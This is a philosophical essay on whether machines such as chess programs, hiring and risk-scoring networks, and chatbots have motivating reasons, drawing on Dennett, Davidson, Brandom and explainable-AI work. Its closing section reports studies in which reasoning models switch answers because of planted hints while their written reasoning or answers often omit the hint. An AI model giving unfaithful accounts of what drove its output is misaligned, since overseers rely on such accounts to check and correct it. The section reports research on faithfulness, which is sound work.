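### What behaviour and simplicity leave open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them. Most such methods assume that people choose well apart from random errors, but human errors are often systematic.

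An agent's policy π determines what it does in every situation. An explanation of the policy consists of a reward function *R*, which specifies how much the agent values each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The explanation fits if *p*(*R*) = π. The observer is assumed to know the whole policy already, so nothing the agent does could surprise the observer.

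Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is very short, because one can choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no goal. An observer who wants to act on the agent's behalf could go badly wrong, since whatever the observer does, there is a possible goal for which it falls short of the best by at least half the greatest possible shortfall.

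When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that simplicity doesn't solve the problem. Consider three explanations of the chess computer's policy:

- It values nothing, and is built so that it makes these moves whatever it values.
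- It values making exactly the moves it makes, and always does what it values most at that moment.
- It hates making exactly those moves, and always does what it hates most.

Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy itself. A short program can turn the policy into any of these three explanations, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. If "the computer wants to win and plays well" is a good explanation, we can also reverse both the goal and the planner, which adds almost nothing to the program. Under the reversed explanation, the computer wants to lose and chooses the moves it considers worst for that goal.

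They also conjecture that the explanation of human behaviour we would find reasonable is much more complex than the silly ones. For example, it would have to specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this informally but do not prove it. The proofs also depend on using a reasonable programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was a single symbol, but only someone who already knew which explanation was sensible would have a reason to choose that language.

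The problem is worse in one way than the quus problem. The quus sceptic relied on nobody having done every sum, whereas here the observer knows everything the agent would do. As *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, when two theories make exactly the same predictions, no data can change their relative probability. If you start out thinking the computer is 99 times as likely to want to win as to want to lose, you will still think so after watching a million games, but your confidence will not have come from the games.

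### Interpreting an agent without a shared standard

Dennett might reply that the intentional stance rules out the self-defeating computer because we begin by treating the computer as rational. That is correct, but this starting point is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, an assumption about goals or reasoning that we can't derive from observation. Davidson's principle of charity is another. An observer who dropped every such assumption to be fair to an alien mind could not work out what it wanted.

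The self-defeating computer may just be an ordinary computer described in a strange way. A programmer can tell a machine to pick the position with the highest score or the one with the lowest penalty, and nobody thinks the second machine is trying to lose. But we can't dismiss the computer that values nothing in this way, because if that explanation is true, the computer has no motivating reasons at all. So behaviour and simplicity together don't determine whether an agent has reasons, or which ones.

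The theorem is about behaviour, so it does not exclude other evidence. The engineers built the chess computer to win, which is a good reason to attribute this goal to it. If the program stores the goal in a separate part, and changing that part makes the machine play to lose, then it is hard to maintain that the machine values nothing. But someone still has to judge which part counts as the goal, and knowledge of origins can mislead us. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's. We would know least about an agent whose origin was unknown and whose inside we couldn't examine.

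People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share normative assumptions. These assumptions are shared among interpreters, so the inference doesn't support the membership claim. If you and a friend both conclude that the computer wants to win, you must share some assumption, but the computer need not have assumed anything.

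The theorem gives more support to a limited form of relativity. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. If two societies start from different assumptions, it may be impossible to tell from an agent's behaviour which of them is right, and an interpretivist might conclude that neither is.

### A machine that looks everything up

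The philosopher Ned Block thought that a machine could behave just as an intelligent being would and yet have no intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined programmers who write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within a fixed time. When a judge types a remark, their machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the one so far and types its next line. The machine seems to discuss anything intelligently, but it only looks up entries in a table.

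A chess version would be a table listing every possible position with its best move. If your back row were unprotected, it would look up the position and move its rook. You could predict its moves from the intentional stance at least as well as those of any other chess computer, but it would not have considered the bishop or noticed that your king had no escape. Chess programs already use tables like this for endings with only a few pieces left.

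One reply is that nobody could build the conversational machine. If a judge makes only ten remarks and has a million to choose from each time, there are 10⁶⁰ sequences of remarks to prepare for, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. Anything real that talked sensibly would have to work out its answers without preparing for every sequence, so in practice successful prediction is a reliable guide to whether something has beliefs. This seems true, but it makes sensible behaviour only evidence of beliefs, and Dennett wanted a closer connection.

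One can also say that the intelligence belongs to the programmers, who thought of a reason for each answer. The machine would then be like a book of chess problems with the solutions at the back. This explains why the machine's answers are good, but anyone who says it accepts Block's point that the machine itself doesn't think.

A determined follower of Dennett could accept that the machine has beliefs, as the theory of real patterns seems to require. The table is like the full list of 900 dots. A much shorter description of the same behaviour exists, so the pattern is there even though the machine doesn't use it. But Dennett did not always hold that a pattern in behaviour is enough. Stich quotes him as saying that if some "people" turned out to be puppets controlled remotely by Martians, this would upset our view of them as believers. Stich answers that it shouldn't, if predictability is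 all that matters, because the puppets would be as predictable as before.

It seems better to add a modest condition about what happens inside the computer. Changing the value that an ordinary chess program gives to rooks would change its play in thousands of positions, because the same information affects all those moves, whereas changing one entry in the lookup table would change only one move. When we say that the computer moved its rook because the move was checkmate, we normally assume that it was sensitive to checkmate in general. An ordinary program meets this condition and the table doesn't. The condition doesn't refer to a community, and giving the table a place in one wouldn't help it meet the condition, because it would still be looking up its responses even if they included challenges, apologies and promises.

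### What people expect of a robot

Psychologists have tried to find out when people take the intentional stance towards robots. In the most elaborate test, the InStance questionnaire, participants see 34 series of photographs of a humanoid robot called iCub. For each series, they move a slider between two descriptions of what iCub is doing. In one series, iCub leans towards its human opponent during a card game while the opponent is looking away, and the descriptions are "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at his opponent's cards" and "iCub was unbalanced for a moment". The researchers score each answer from 0 to 100 and average the scores.

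Datteri objects that such tests cover only half of the intentional stance. They measure whether people attribute beliefs and desires to a robot, but not whether people expect it to act rationally on them. A pedestrian might think that a driverless car wants to avoid hurting anyone, but still step back from the crossing because he thinks the car sometimes acts irrationally.

Datteri's main example is a robotic vacuum cleaner with a low battery. Suppose three observers agree that it wants to recharge and believes that the charger is in the kitchen. The first expects it to do the most rational thing, and the second expects the least rational. The third has noticed that it goes to whichever room it thinks the charger is in, and has no view about whether this is rational. A questionnaire about the robot's beliefs and desires would not distinguish the observers, although the second makes a different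 prediction from the others. People can also regard a machine as rational without attributing a mind to it. A thermostat may have the goal of keeping a room warm, and be very good at it, without wanting anything.

The second observer reverses only how the machine chooses, so we can refute her by watching it drive to the kitchen. The self-defeating chess computer was harder to rule out because its goal was reversed too. A better questionnaire would therefore have to ask about rationality together with beliefs and desires, since none of these produces a prediction alone.

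Datteri is right that observers can attribute beliefs to a machine without expecting it to be rational, as Stich did with the boy at the lemonade stand. It is less clear that they could do so if the machine were never rational. The attribution would then explain nothing, as with an island animal whose behaviour fits no set of wants and beliefs better than any other.

Datteri suggests that researchers could learn from an experiment that György Gergely and colleagues published in 1995. One group of twelve-month-olds watched a ball curve around an obstacle to reach a certain point. Another group watched it take the same path when the obstacle was not in its way. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Infants in the first group were more surprised when the ball took its usual curved path than when it went straight, although they had never seen it go straight. They seem to have expected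 it to take the shortest available route to its goal. The ball had no goal, so even one-year-olds can take the intentional stance towards something that has no reasons.

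## A hiring program: does it have reasons for rejecting an applicant?

A chess computer's goal is easy to state. It is harder to state the goal of a program that has learned from past cases how to rank job applicants, and harder still to say why it ranks one person below another. The philosopher Kevin Baum and his colleagues Mantel, Schmidt and Speith argued in 2022 that such programs should explain their outputs by giving their reasons, as a human adviser would.

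In their main example, a personnel manager called Herbert is filling an important post with a program's help. He has gone through the ten best applications himself and put April, a Black woman, among his top three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. The program leaves her out of its top three. (In a simpler version, the program works without a manager and ranks her last.)

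Herbert cannot tell whether he or the program is right. The program may have ranked April low because people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Or it may be biased against Black women, perhaps because it marks applicants down for certain colleges, hobbies and postcodes. A trustworthy watchdog has accredited it, so he can't simply ignore its ranking. Baum and colleagues think that if he follows a biased ranking with no way of knowing it is biased, he is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her. If he knew the program's reasons, he could compare them with his own.

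### Reasons without awareness

Baum and colleagues use "motivating reason" in a looser, functional sense. On their account, a piece of information is a program's motivating reason if it plays a certain role in producing the output. The information can be false, just as Othello's reason was. The agent does not have to be aware of anything as favouring the action, and they do not claim that the program does any reasoning.

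Whether information gives a program a motivating reason depends largely on the role the information plays. Information about smoke plays a role in setting off a smoke detector, but few people would say that the detector had a motivating reason. Baum and colleagues have a richer role in mind. They distinguish information that a program treats as favouring a recommendation from information that it treats as counting against the recommendation, or as cancelling or weakening another consideration. But it is not obvious what it means for a program to treat information as favouring something, and their critics concentrate on this point.

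Finding the information is also difficult. Many of these programs are neural networks, made of many simple units whose connections are adjusted during training. The relevant information may be spread over thousands of units, or may be too complicated for anyone to follow. Baum and colleagues consider that a program might use concepts too different from ours to translate, though they cite Davidson's doubts about whether this makes sense. They reply to these difficulties that our explanations of human actions are also approximations. One could build a simpler system that makes nearly the same recommendations for applicants similar to April, and identify the reasons from that system.

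A method called LIME works similarly. It makes small changes to one case, records how the program's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Suppose that a foreign language and work abroad each add 2 points to an applicant's score, but that having both subtracts 6 points, because the program has learned that such people soon leave. Let *L* be 1 for applicants with a foreign language and *A* be 1 for those who have worked abroad, and let each be 0 otherwise.

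| Applicant | Program's score | Formula fitted near April: 6 − 4*L* − 4*A* | Formula fitted near an applicant with neither: 2*L* + 2*A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and work abroad (April) | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Language only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Work abroad only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Each formula is exactly right about the applicant it was made for and about anyone who differs from that applicant in only one respect. But knowing a foreign language counts against an applicant in one formula and in her favour in the other.

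In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) object to LIME for this kind of reason. If a bank's program refuses Steve a loan, the formula that explains his refusal will not explain its decision about Stacey, because a straight line that touches a curve at one point cannot follow it everywhere. They call such explanations rationalisations, which purport to give motivating reasons but give normative reasons at most. They would rather ask whether the benefits and harms of using a program are ethically acceptable. They point out that we trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works.

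Defenders of these methods reply that good scientific models also simplify and distort. That seems right, but it matters what a model leaves out. The formula fitted near April correctly implies that she would score higher without her foreign language, but it doesn't show that the combination is the problem, which is what Herbert needs to know. A slightly more complicated formula with a term for the combination would show this. The example therefore counts against very simple formulas rather than against every attempt to find a program's reasons with a simpler model.

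### Disagreeing about facts and about what they favour

Once Herbert has the program's reasons, he can find out whether he and the program disagree about the facts, or agree on the facts but disagree about what they favour. If they disagree about the facts, he can check the application. He may, for example, have misread it and credited April with more experience than she has.

Baum and colleagues give an example of this second kind of disagreement. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university, and both Herbert and the program have this information. Both stop counting her Yale degree in her favour. The program also counts the bribe against her, as evidence that she lacks integrity. Herbert, a man of low moral character, counts the bribe in her favour, because someone from a rich and well-connected family could be useful to the company.

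Herbert needs to know what role each fact played and how much weight it had. An explanation that mentioned only what would have changed the result would not show this. If he learned that the program would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he still could not tell whether it had counted the bribe against her or had merely discounted the degree.

Herbert and the program do not need to share a standard for judging bribes, and the explanation is useful partly because their standards differ. But Herbert must understand how a bribe could count against an applicant. If the program had marked April down for the number of commas in her covering letter, he could accept that the commas caused her low score, but he would not know how to weigh them against her experience until he learned what they were supposed to indicate. Here, he needs a shared standard to use the explanation. On the functional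 notion, the commas could be the program's motivating reason even if no one saw the point of them.

### Explaining a network by its beliefs

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, the philosopher John Zerilli gives a different defence of such explanations, based on Dennett's intentional stance. He considers a network that classifies a prisoner as likely or unlikely to reoffend by passing 80 pieces of information about the prisoner through three layers of 10, 40 and 4 units. Its "beliefs" include this information and the generalisations it acquired in training. One such generalisation might be that offenders are high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness, and low-risk otherwise. Anyone who knew this could predict that the network would classify a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 as low-risk.

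Zerilli argues that we accept explanations of this kind from people. If a council bans tall buildings, it can explain the ban to residents by saying that it wanted to protect local parks and believed the ban would do so. Residents don't expect an account of what happened in the councillors' brains. A network that takes over an official's job should, other things being equal, meet the same standard, especially since brains are at least as hard to understand as networks. Zerilli thinks a good explanation must be brief and let us predict what the system will do in other cases, but need not describe how the system works inside.

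His best example is a network that researchers trained to distinguish wolves from huskies. LIME revealed that it relied on snow, because the wolves in its training pictures usually stood in snow and the huskies didn't. In Zerilli's terms, the network believed that snow in a picture indicates a wolf. We can see at once that this was a bad reason because we know that snow is not a property of wolves, just as we have to know what competent chess is to assess a chess move. Zerilli holds that an explanation lets us assess a decision only if we already know the norms of the relevant field. Those norms belong to whoever is assessing the network, and the network does not have to accept or even represent them.

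It is less clear that the network has reasons of its own. Zerilli uses "belief" for whatever plays the part in explaining a machine that belief plays in explaining a person, a use he says is neither literal nor merely metaphorical. He admits that the network's desires are trivial, since it only "wants" to assign a risk score. With a human parole officer we also have to consider other motives, such as a secret connection with the prisoner, but we can always assume that the network will act on its beliefs. This makes its beliefs hard to distinguish from a list of rules connecting inputs with outputs, which we could use to make the same predictions. Zerilli accepts that explanations that don't mention beliefs would do just as well if they were equally brief and accurate.

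Judging explanations by how well they predict can also lead us to the wrong reason. Suppose a network has no information about race but relies on age and criminal record, which are correlated with race in its data. An explanation that cited race might predict the network's scores well. Zerilli says this explanation would be somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it would draw attention to a real correlation. On Baum and colleagues' account, though, race could not be the network's motivating reason, because the network had no information about it. Their account is closer to what we ordinarily mean, since we distinguish a man who refuses to hire Black applicants from a man whose rule about postcodes happens to exclude them, even if both turn away the same people.

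### What the explanation would have to show

Graff (2025) replies to Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, arguing that these explanations are not reason explanations. He distinguishes two families of views about what a reason explanation is and argues that neither fits such programs.

On causal or dispositional views, someone acts for a reason if the right kind of inner state or disposition leads to the action. Herbert might reject an applicant because he believes she will soon leave. But he also takes her leaving to count against hiring her, and Graff thinks a normative attitude like this is characteristic of motivating reasons. In the program, a certain pattern in the application lowers the score. It is unclear what would make it true that the program takes the pattern to count against the applicant, rather than just that one number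 affects another.

Baum and colleagues can answer that their functional notion does not require such an attitude. This is consistent, but it makes the dispute partly verbal, since Graff could agree that information plays a role in producing the output and deny that this is enough for a motivating reason. Baum and colleagues could also argue that the attitude is just a complex disposition. If a program lowers an applicant's score when she seems likely to leave, lowers it less when the post is temporary, and does not lower it when she has signed a long contract, its behaviour resembles that of someone who understands why leaving matters, and Graff would have to say what the program still lacks.

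On interpretive views, a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. Graff thinks anyone who gives such an explanation must therefore be able to answer further questions about why the reason mattered. If we ask Herbert why it matters that an applicant will soon leave, he can say that managers are expensive to replace and that he wants the company to do well. If we ask the same about the program, we can describe the records it learned from, but that only explains how it came to lower the score. We can also mention the company's interest in keeping its managers, but that is not the program's perspective.

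Many people apply rules without knowing the point of them, and their decisions can still be intelligible from their own point of view. A clerk who rejects every late application may have no idea why the deadline matters, but the clerk presumably wants to do the job properly, or at least to keep it. Graff requires a decision-maker to have recognisable concerns and beliefs, and he denies that black-box programs have them.

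The shared standard in this argument is something like Davidson's. We must be able to see what the decision-maker cares about and why its decision would seem sensible to it, but the decision-maker need not belong to our society. A Zande farmer meets this condition easily, and a Martian might. A program that pursued an intelligible goal of its own in many different situations might also meet it, so Graff's argument applies to the hiring program because of what that program is like, not because it is a machine.

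Graff relies on a stronger social condition for moral reasons. In his doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, which he defended in March 2026, he draws on Wittgenstein to argue that AI systems have no moral reasons because they do not share our "form of life". According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, he thinks people can make moral choices because they belong to a moral community, whose members learn from one another and hold one another responsible. This is the membership claim restricted to moral reasons. Someone could accept it and still think that a program has other kinds of reasons, such as a reason to prefer the more experienced applicant. Graff's objection to reason explanations also does not depend on the claim about moral community.

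### What giving a reason does to the person who gives it

Peters objects to the comparison with human decisions that Zerilli relies on. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* accepts that people do not fully know what determines their decisions. But when people give a reason, they often go on to regulate themselves so that what they think and do confirms it.

Suppose Herbert tells a colleague that he rejected a man for lack of experience, when perhaps he just disliked the man's manner. Having said it, he may feel obliged to reject the next applicant with equally little experience, even one he likes. His explanation becomes a better guide to his conduct because he gave it. When LIME produces a formula for April, nothing in the hiring program changes. If the formula is wrong about the next applicant, the program will not adjust its ranking to fit.

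A defender of Zerilli could answer that a program does not need to regulate itself if it already follows the same rule every time. Its settings don't change from Monday to Friday, as Herbert's moods may. But this consistency helps only if the explanation describes the rule correctly, and the table shows that an explanation can be right about one applicant and badly wrong about another. Engineers could also retrain a program until it fitted its explanations, but then they, rather than the program, would be doing the regulating.

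Peters's argument resembles Brandom's account, in which anyone who makes a claim becomes answerable for it. But it mainly concerns how far we can trust explanations, and it does not imply that a program has no motivating reasons. A man who never explained himself could still act for reasons. The shared standard concerns what listeners expect. When people hear a reason, they assume, normally with justification, that the speaker will try to live up to it. Peters worries that they will assume the same of machines, much as Graff worries that talk of a program's reasons will lead people to rely on the program too much.

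### Are the reasons real?

Eva Schmidt, one of Baum's co-authors, defended a stronger claim in a workshop talk. According to her abstract in the programme, Utrecht University's *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, it can sometimes be appropriate to explain what AI systems do by their practical reasons. Such explanations can be faithful, "not mere convenient fictions", because they can describe what really drives the output. *The Reasons of AI Systems*, by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, starts from the premise that we use these systems because they work so well for us, and defends its conclusion against four objections.

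The 2022 article suggests how one might argue that a program that works well has reasons. If a program recommends good applicants in a wide range of circumstances, this is presumably not luck, so it must be responding to facts that make them good applicants. Those facts are normative reasons for hiring them. If the same facts also drive the program's output, someone who cites them is describing what actually produced it, not just telling a convenient story.

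Anyone who argues this way has to explain why the argument does not also apply to smoke detectors, which work well for us too. They also have to account for programs that work well by relying on something other than what favours the action. Zerilli mentions a system that found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover. The correlation was real, probably because doctors treated these patients more aggressively. A program could use it to predict recovery well, but using it to decide who could safely go without treatment would put patients in danger. So a program's success at prediction does not show that it is responding to reasons for action.

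The premise relies on a shared standard because it says that these systems work well *for us*. We judge a hiring program's success by whether it finds people we would consider good employees. The program does not have to share this standard, but without it we could not use the program's success as evidence that it responds to reasons. A system that did very well by a standard we could not recognise might also be responding to reasons, but this argument would give us no grounds for thinking so.

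### Reasons inside a network

Finding reasons inside the network itself would help make explanations faithful. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) propose a way to do this in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*. They consider only epistemic reasons (reasons for believing something) and treat them as forces that can add up or oppose one another.

They tested the method on a network that recognises handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. They showed it 1,024 images and recorded how active each unit, or neuron, was for each image. The list of a neuron's activations is its "reasons vector". To find out how strongly a neuron speaks for the proposition that an image shows a 3, they start with equal probabilities for all the images. They multiply the probability of each image by *e* raised to the neuron's activation for that image, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The strength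 of the reason is then

½ ln (new odds of a 3 ÷ old odds of a 3).

For example, if a neuron had an activation of 2 when the digit was a 3 and 0 otherwise, it would multiply the odds of a 3 by *e*², or about 7.4, and the strength would be 1. A negative strength means that the neuron counts against the proposition. The same neuron can count in favor of several propositions, and a group of neurons has a reasons vector equal to the sum of its members' vectors.

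Neurons in the early layers of the network mostly counted weakly for or against a 3, and those in later layers counted more strongly. To check that these strengths reflected how the network worked, Hornischer and Leitgeb altered the neurons' activations. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against that digit and pushed their activations hard in the opposite direction. For nine of the ten digits, the network stopped recognising the digit every time. It was harder to make the network recognise a particular digit that was not there. When they did the same to the neurons that counted most strongly for that digit, they succeeded about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits.

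These interventions partly answer the charge that such explanations are rationalisations, because they concern the network itself and not a simpler substitute. They also identify inner states that affect the output roughly as reasons for the answer should, which a causal theory of reasons can use. But they do not show that the network takes anything to be a reason. Similarly, dark clouds give anyone who sees them a reason to expect rain, but the clouds don't believe that it will rain.

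The method also has part of the quus problem. Hornischer and Leitgeb identify a proposition with the set of sampled cases in which it is true. If every wolf in the sample stood in snow and nothing else did, "this is a wolf" and "there is snow here" would be the same proposition, and a neuron would support both equally. More varied pictures would separate these two, but no finite sample can separate every pair. The researchers choose the sample and the labels, so they test for propositions that people already find worth distinguishing. The network may sort its inputs in some other way, which researchers using the method would discover only if they thought to test for it.

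Applied to Herbert's program, the method might find a group of neurons that strongly supported the proposition that April would leave within a year. That would be a reason to believe she would leave, but it would be a reason not to hire her only if someone wanted her to stay. As far as anyone can tell, only Herbert and the company want that.

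## Chatbots: systems that state reasons

The hiring program did not explain its ranking, so people had to work out what its reasons were. A chatbot offers reasons itself. If someone asks whether whales are fish, it answers that they are mammals, because they breathe air and feed their young on milk. If the person objects that whales live in the sea, it replies that an animal's habitat doesn't determine what kind of animal it is. Unlike Brandom's parrot, it can give reasons, answer objections, and take back a claim when someone shows that the claim is wrong.

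A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text a word or part of a word at a time. Engineers first train the model to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. They usually then train it further to give answers that human raters prefer. The collection contains many examples of people defending claims and criticising one another, so the model learns to produce arguments too.

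Chatbots are a hard case because they follow human patterns of reason-giving much more closely than chimpanzees do, but might have learned only how justifications usually go. If an animal that had never met a human began to justify its claims, we would have to suppose that it understood something about justification. We can't assume the same of a language model. Searle would deny that it understands anything, for the reason he gave with the Chinese Room. Philosophers who follow Brandom disagree with one another about a separate question, whether a chatbot is answerable for what it says.

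### Claims that nobody stands behind

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that chatbots do not make claims. On Brandom's view, claiming something is doing something one is responsible for. Sparrow and Flenady hold that machines cannot be morally responsible for anything, and conclude that machines cannot assert anything.

They think that a thing can be responsible only if we can make sense of its feeling remorse. We use people's faces and voices to tell remorse from irritation at being caught, and something that looks like a filing cabinet gives us no such evidence. They add that readers who reject this explanation can still accept the argument, as long as they agree that machines are not morally responsible.

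Suppose a chatbot tells a pharmacist that two drugs are safe to take together. According to Sparrow and Flenady, its output can justify her belief only if some person vouches for it, such as a regulator who has checked how often the chatbot is right. If the output is wrong, that person must answer for the mistake and cannot blame the machine. The community decides who is qualified to vouch, and it can revise that decision, as judges can depart from precedent.

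They sometimes make the stronger claim that a machine's statements in themselves provide no reason for belief. That seems to go too far. Brandom allows that we can infer from the parrot's squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together. Similarly, a pharmacist who has noticed that the chatbot is nearly always right about drugs can treat its statements as evidence, as she would a thermometer reading, but she has no one else to hold to account if she is wrong.

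Sparrow and Flenady accept that OpenAI's ChatGPT can sometimes report that red things are coloured and not green. But they think that having the concept of red also involves acting on it, and ChatGPT cannot stop at a red light. They compare it to the two-year-old in Brandom's example, who announces that the house is on fire but doesn't try to leave. This was a fair point about a program that only produced text. Language models now also work as agents that run programs and send messages, so their actions can be consistent or inconsistent with what they say. The argument therefore has to rely on responsibility.

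Brandom's own examples make that difficult. He credits a four-year-old with understanding "red", although few people would hold her morally responsible for much. An adult who is incapable of remorse can still tell you that the shop is closed. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that we can at least imagine these people feeling remorse. But a speaker seems answerable for a claim as long as they must defend or withdraw it and lose credibility if they do neither.

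### Following a norm or matching a pattern

"LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" argues that language models do not meet even this weaker condition. According to Sambrotta (2026) in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, the argument relies on Brandom's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with one. When a child learns to speak, adults treat what she says as right or wrong and hold her to it. A language model instead learns which words tend to follow which. Feedback from human raters changes those tendencies but, on this view, does not teach the model to treat anything as correct.

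Sambrotta considers several other ways to classify what chatbots say. They might speak for someone else, as a press officer speaks for a minister, but we usually can't identify anyone whose claims they are making. They might be halfway to making assertions, like a child learning to talk. Sambrotta rejects this on the grounds that models respond to a different kind of norm, which concerns only what words occur together. Or users might be playing make-believe, treating the output as if a person had asserted it. Sambrotta concludes that chatbots simulate assertion and proposes calling the results "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions although nobody takes on the commitment.

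The contrast between learning norms and learning statistics is less clear than it looks. We could also describe the child's education in purely causal terms, as frowns and smiles that change what she is disposed to say. And human raters mark a model's answers as better or worse, while users complain when it contradicts itself. The difference must therefore lie in what the learner makes of the correction. But the child's training is finite too, so the quus problem arises for her as well as for the model. Sambrotta says that we can't settle whether a system understands from its performance alone. That may be true, but we mostly rely on performance when we judge that a child has understood.

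*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that when a model imitates the steps of human reasoning, the imitation is reasoning, because it can produce new information. For some activities, imitating them plausibly amounts to doing them. Someone who imitates a schoolchild adding 68 and 57, and writes down 125, has added the numbers. But an actor who imitates a promise on stage has not promised anything. If reasoning is like addition and assertion is like promising, a chatbot could reason without asserting anything. Brandom could not easily accept this, because he explains reasoning through the public practice of making and defending claims.

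In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) starts from Brandom's philosophy and reaches a more favourable conclusion. He argues that the complexity of neural networks does not prevent AI systems from being rational agents, and that any system that can take part in Brandom's game belongs in the space of reasons. Brandom has defended the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges can't distinguish its typed conversation from a person's.

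A chatbot can make many of the moves. With a camera, it could take Ana's part in the conversation about the scarf, reporting the colour, answering Ben's question about the lamp, and backing down when he read the label. But Ana's claims still bind her the next day, whereas a chatbot's concession binds nobody if the next conversation begins with no record of it. Engineers can reduce this difference by building systems that remember past conversations.

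### A test for commitment

If performance in conversation is not enough to show that a system is committed to anything, we need another test. *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) proposes one that does not require knowing what the system believes. A commitment is more than a tendency to behave in a certain way, since someone can be committed to helping people in need and often fail, provided she accepts criticism and tries to do better. Fleig-Goldstein argues that a system has such a commitment if and only if it has a "meta-reflective capacity", the ability to keep doing as well as its limits allow when those limits change.

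To test whether a chatbot is committed to being consistent, for example, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. They give it a long task in which it has to avoid contradicting itself.
2. They identify something that limits its performance, such as how much text it can take in at once.
3. They raise or lower that limit.
4. They check whether it changes its method so that it still does as well as any system could under the new limit.

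A chess program might use a rule of thumb that works well when it can look five moves ahead. If it became able to look fifty moves ahead and kept using the same rule, it would fail the test. Doing equally well after a change counts only if the system had to adapt. Otherwise a stone would count as committed to avoiding meat, because it never eats any, even when it is given no other food.

The test also allows for degrees of commitment. One vegan might eat meat when she is very hungry or wants to be polite, another only when she is starving on a desert island, and a third never. Fleig-Goldstein considers one commitment stronger than another if it fails in only some of the conditions in which the other fails, and in no others. If one person gives in only to hunger and another only to embarrassment, neither is more committed. Of two people who would both eat meat on the island, one may think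 that she would be doing wrong, while the other thinks that the rule has an exception for survival. More self-control would change only the first person's behavior.

The capacity may be necessary for a commitment, but it does not seem sufficient. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system with this capacity in chess is committed to winning. A program might search fewer moves more carefully whenever its clock ran low, and adapt just as well to every other limit. It would pursue its goal very flexibly, but we would have no reason to think it regarded losing as its own failure. The proposal still gives researchers something to measure. If it works, it also counts against the membership claim, because an animal that had always been alone could have the capacity.

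### Stated reasons and the reasons that work

If a chatbot's reasons are commitments, they should be connected to what it does. Many recent models, called reasoning models, write out a chain of thought before they answer. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert chose option C, to test whether the chain of thought mentions what changed the answer.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a typical design. Twelve models answer 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The researchers count a hint as influential if the model switches to the option it suggests. The models switched 10,276 times, or after about 29% of the hints. Some of these switches may be coincidences, since an unsure model might have changed its answer anyway. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought acknowledges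 the hint.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran experiments with hints. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models reported relying on the hint less than 20% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the model's thinking separately from the answer it gives the user. The table shows the results for 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer.

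| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Thinking does not mention it | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

The answer left out the hint in about two thirds of cases, but the thinking mentioned it in nearly 88%. This figure is much higher than the one for Anthropic's experiments, partly because the researchers looked for keywords from the hint. A model could write "the note says C, but I'll work it out myself", then follow the note, and still be counted as mentioning it.

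*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that every model tested was more likely to say it was acting on someone's preference when the preference was explicit than when it was only implied. The paper distinguishes mentioning a reason from depending on the written reasoning. To test for dependence, researchers have to change the written reasoning, for example by inserting a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* does this and argues that how much the text affects the answer varies with the difficulty of the task.

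People also give reasons that did not move them, so these results do not show that models lack motivating reasons. An interpretivist can say that a model chose C because the hint pointed to C, if this predicts its choices better than its own explanation does. The results therefore favour attributing reasons based on a system's behaviour rather than its own explanations. Someone who thinks reasons are inner representations can point to the many cases in which the hint appeared in the model's thinking, although the presence of a keyword there is not strong evidence that the model treated the hint as a reason.

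The results are harder to apply to Brandom's account. A speaker can be entitled to a claim even if the reasons she gives are not what led her to it. A juror, for example, might suspect a man because of his face and still present good evidence that he is guilty. Similarly, a chatbot that doesn't mention the hint but defends option C well can still be taking part in the game of giving and asking for reasons. But the experiments support Peters's worry that people will wrongly expect a machine to stick to the reasons it gives.

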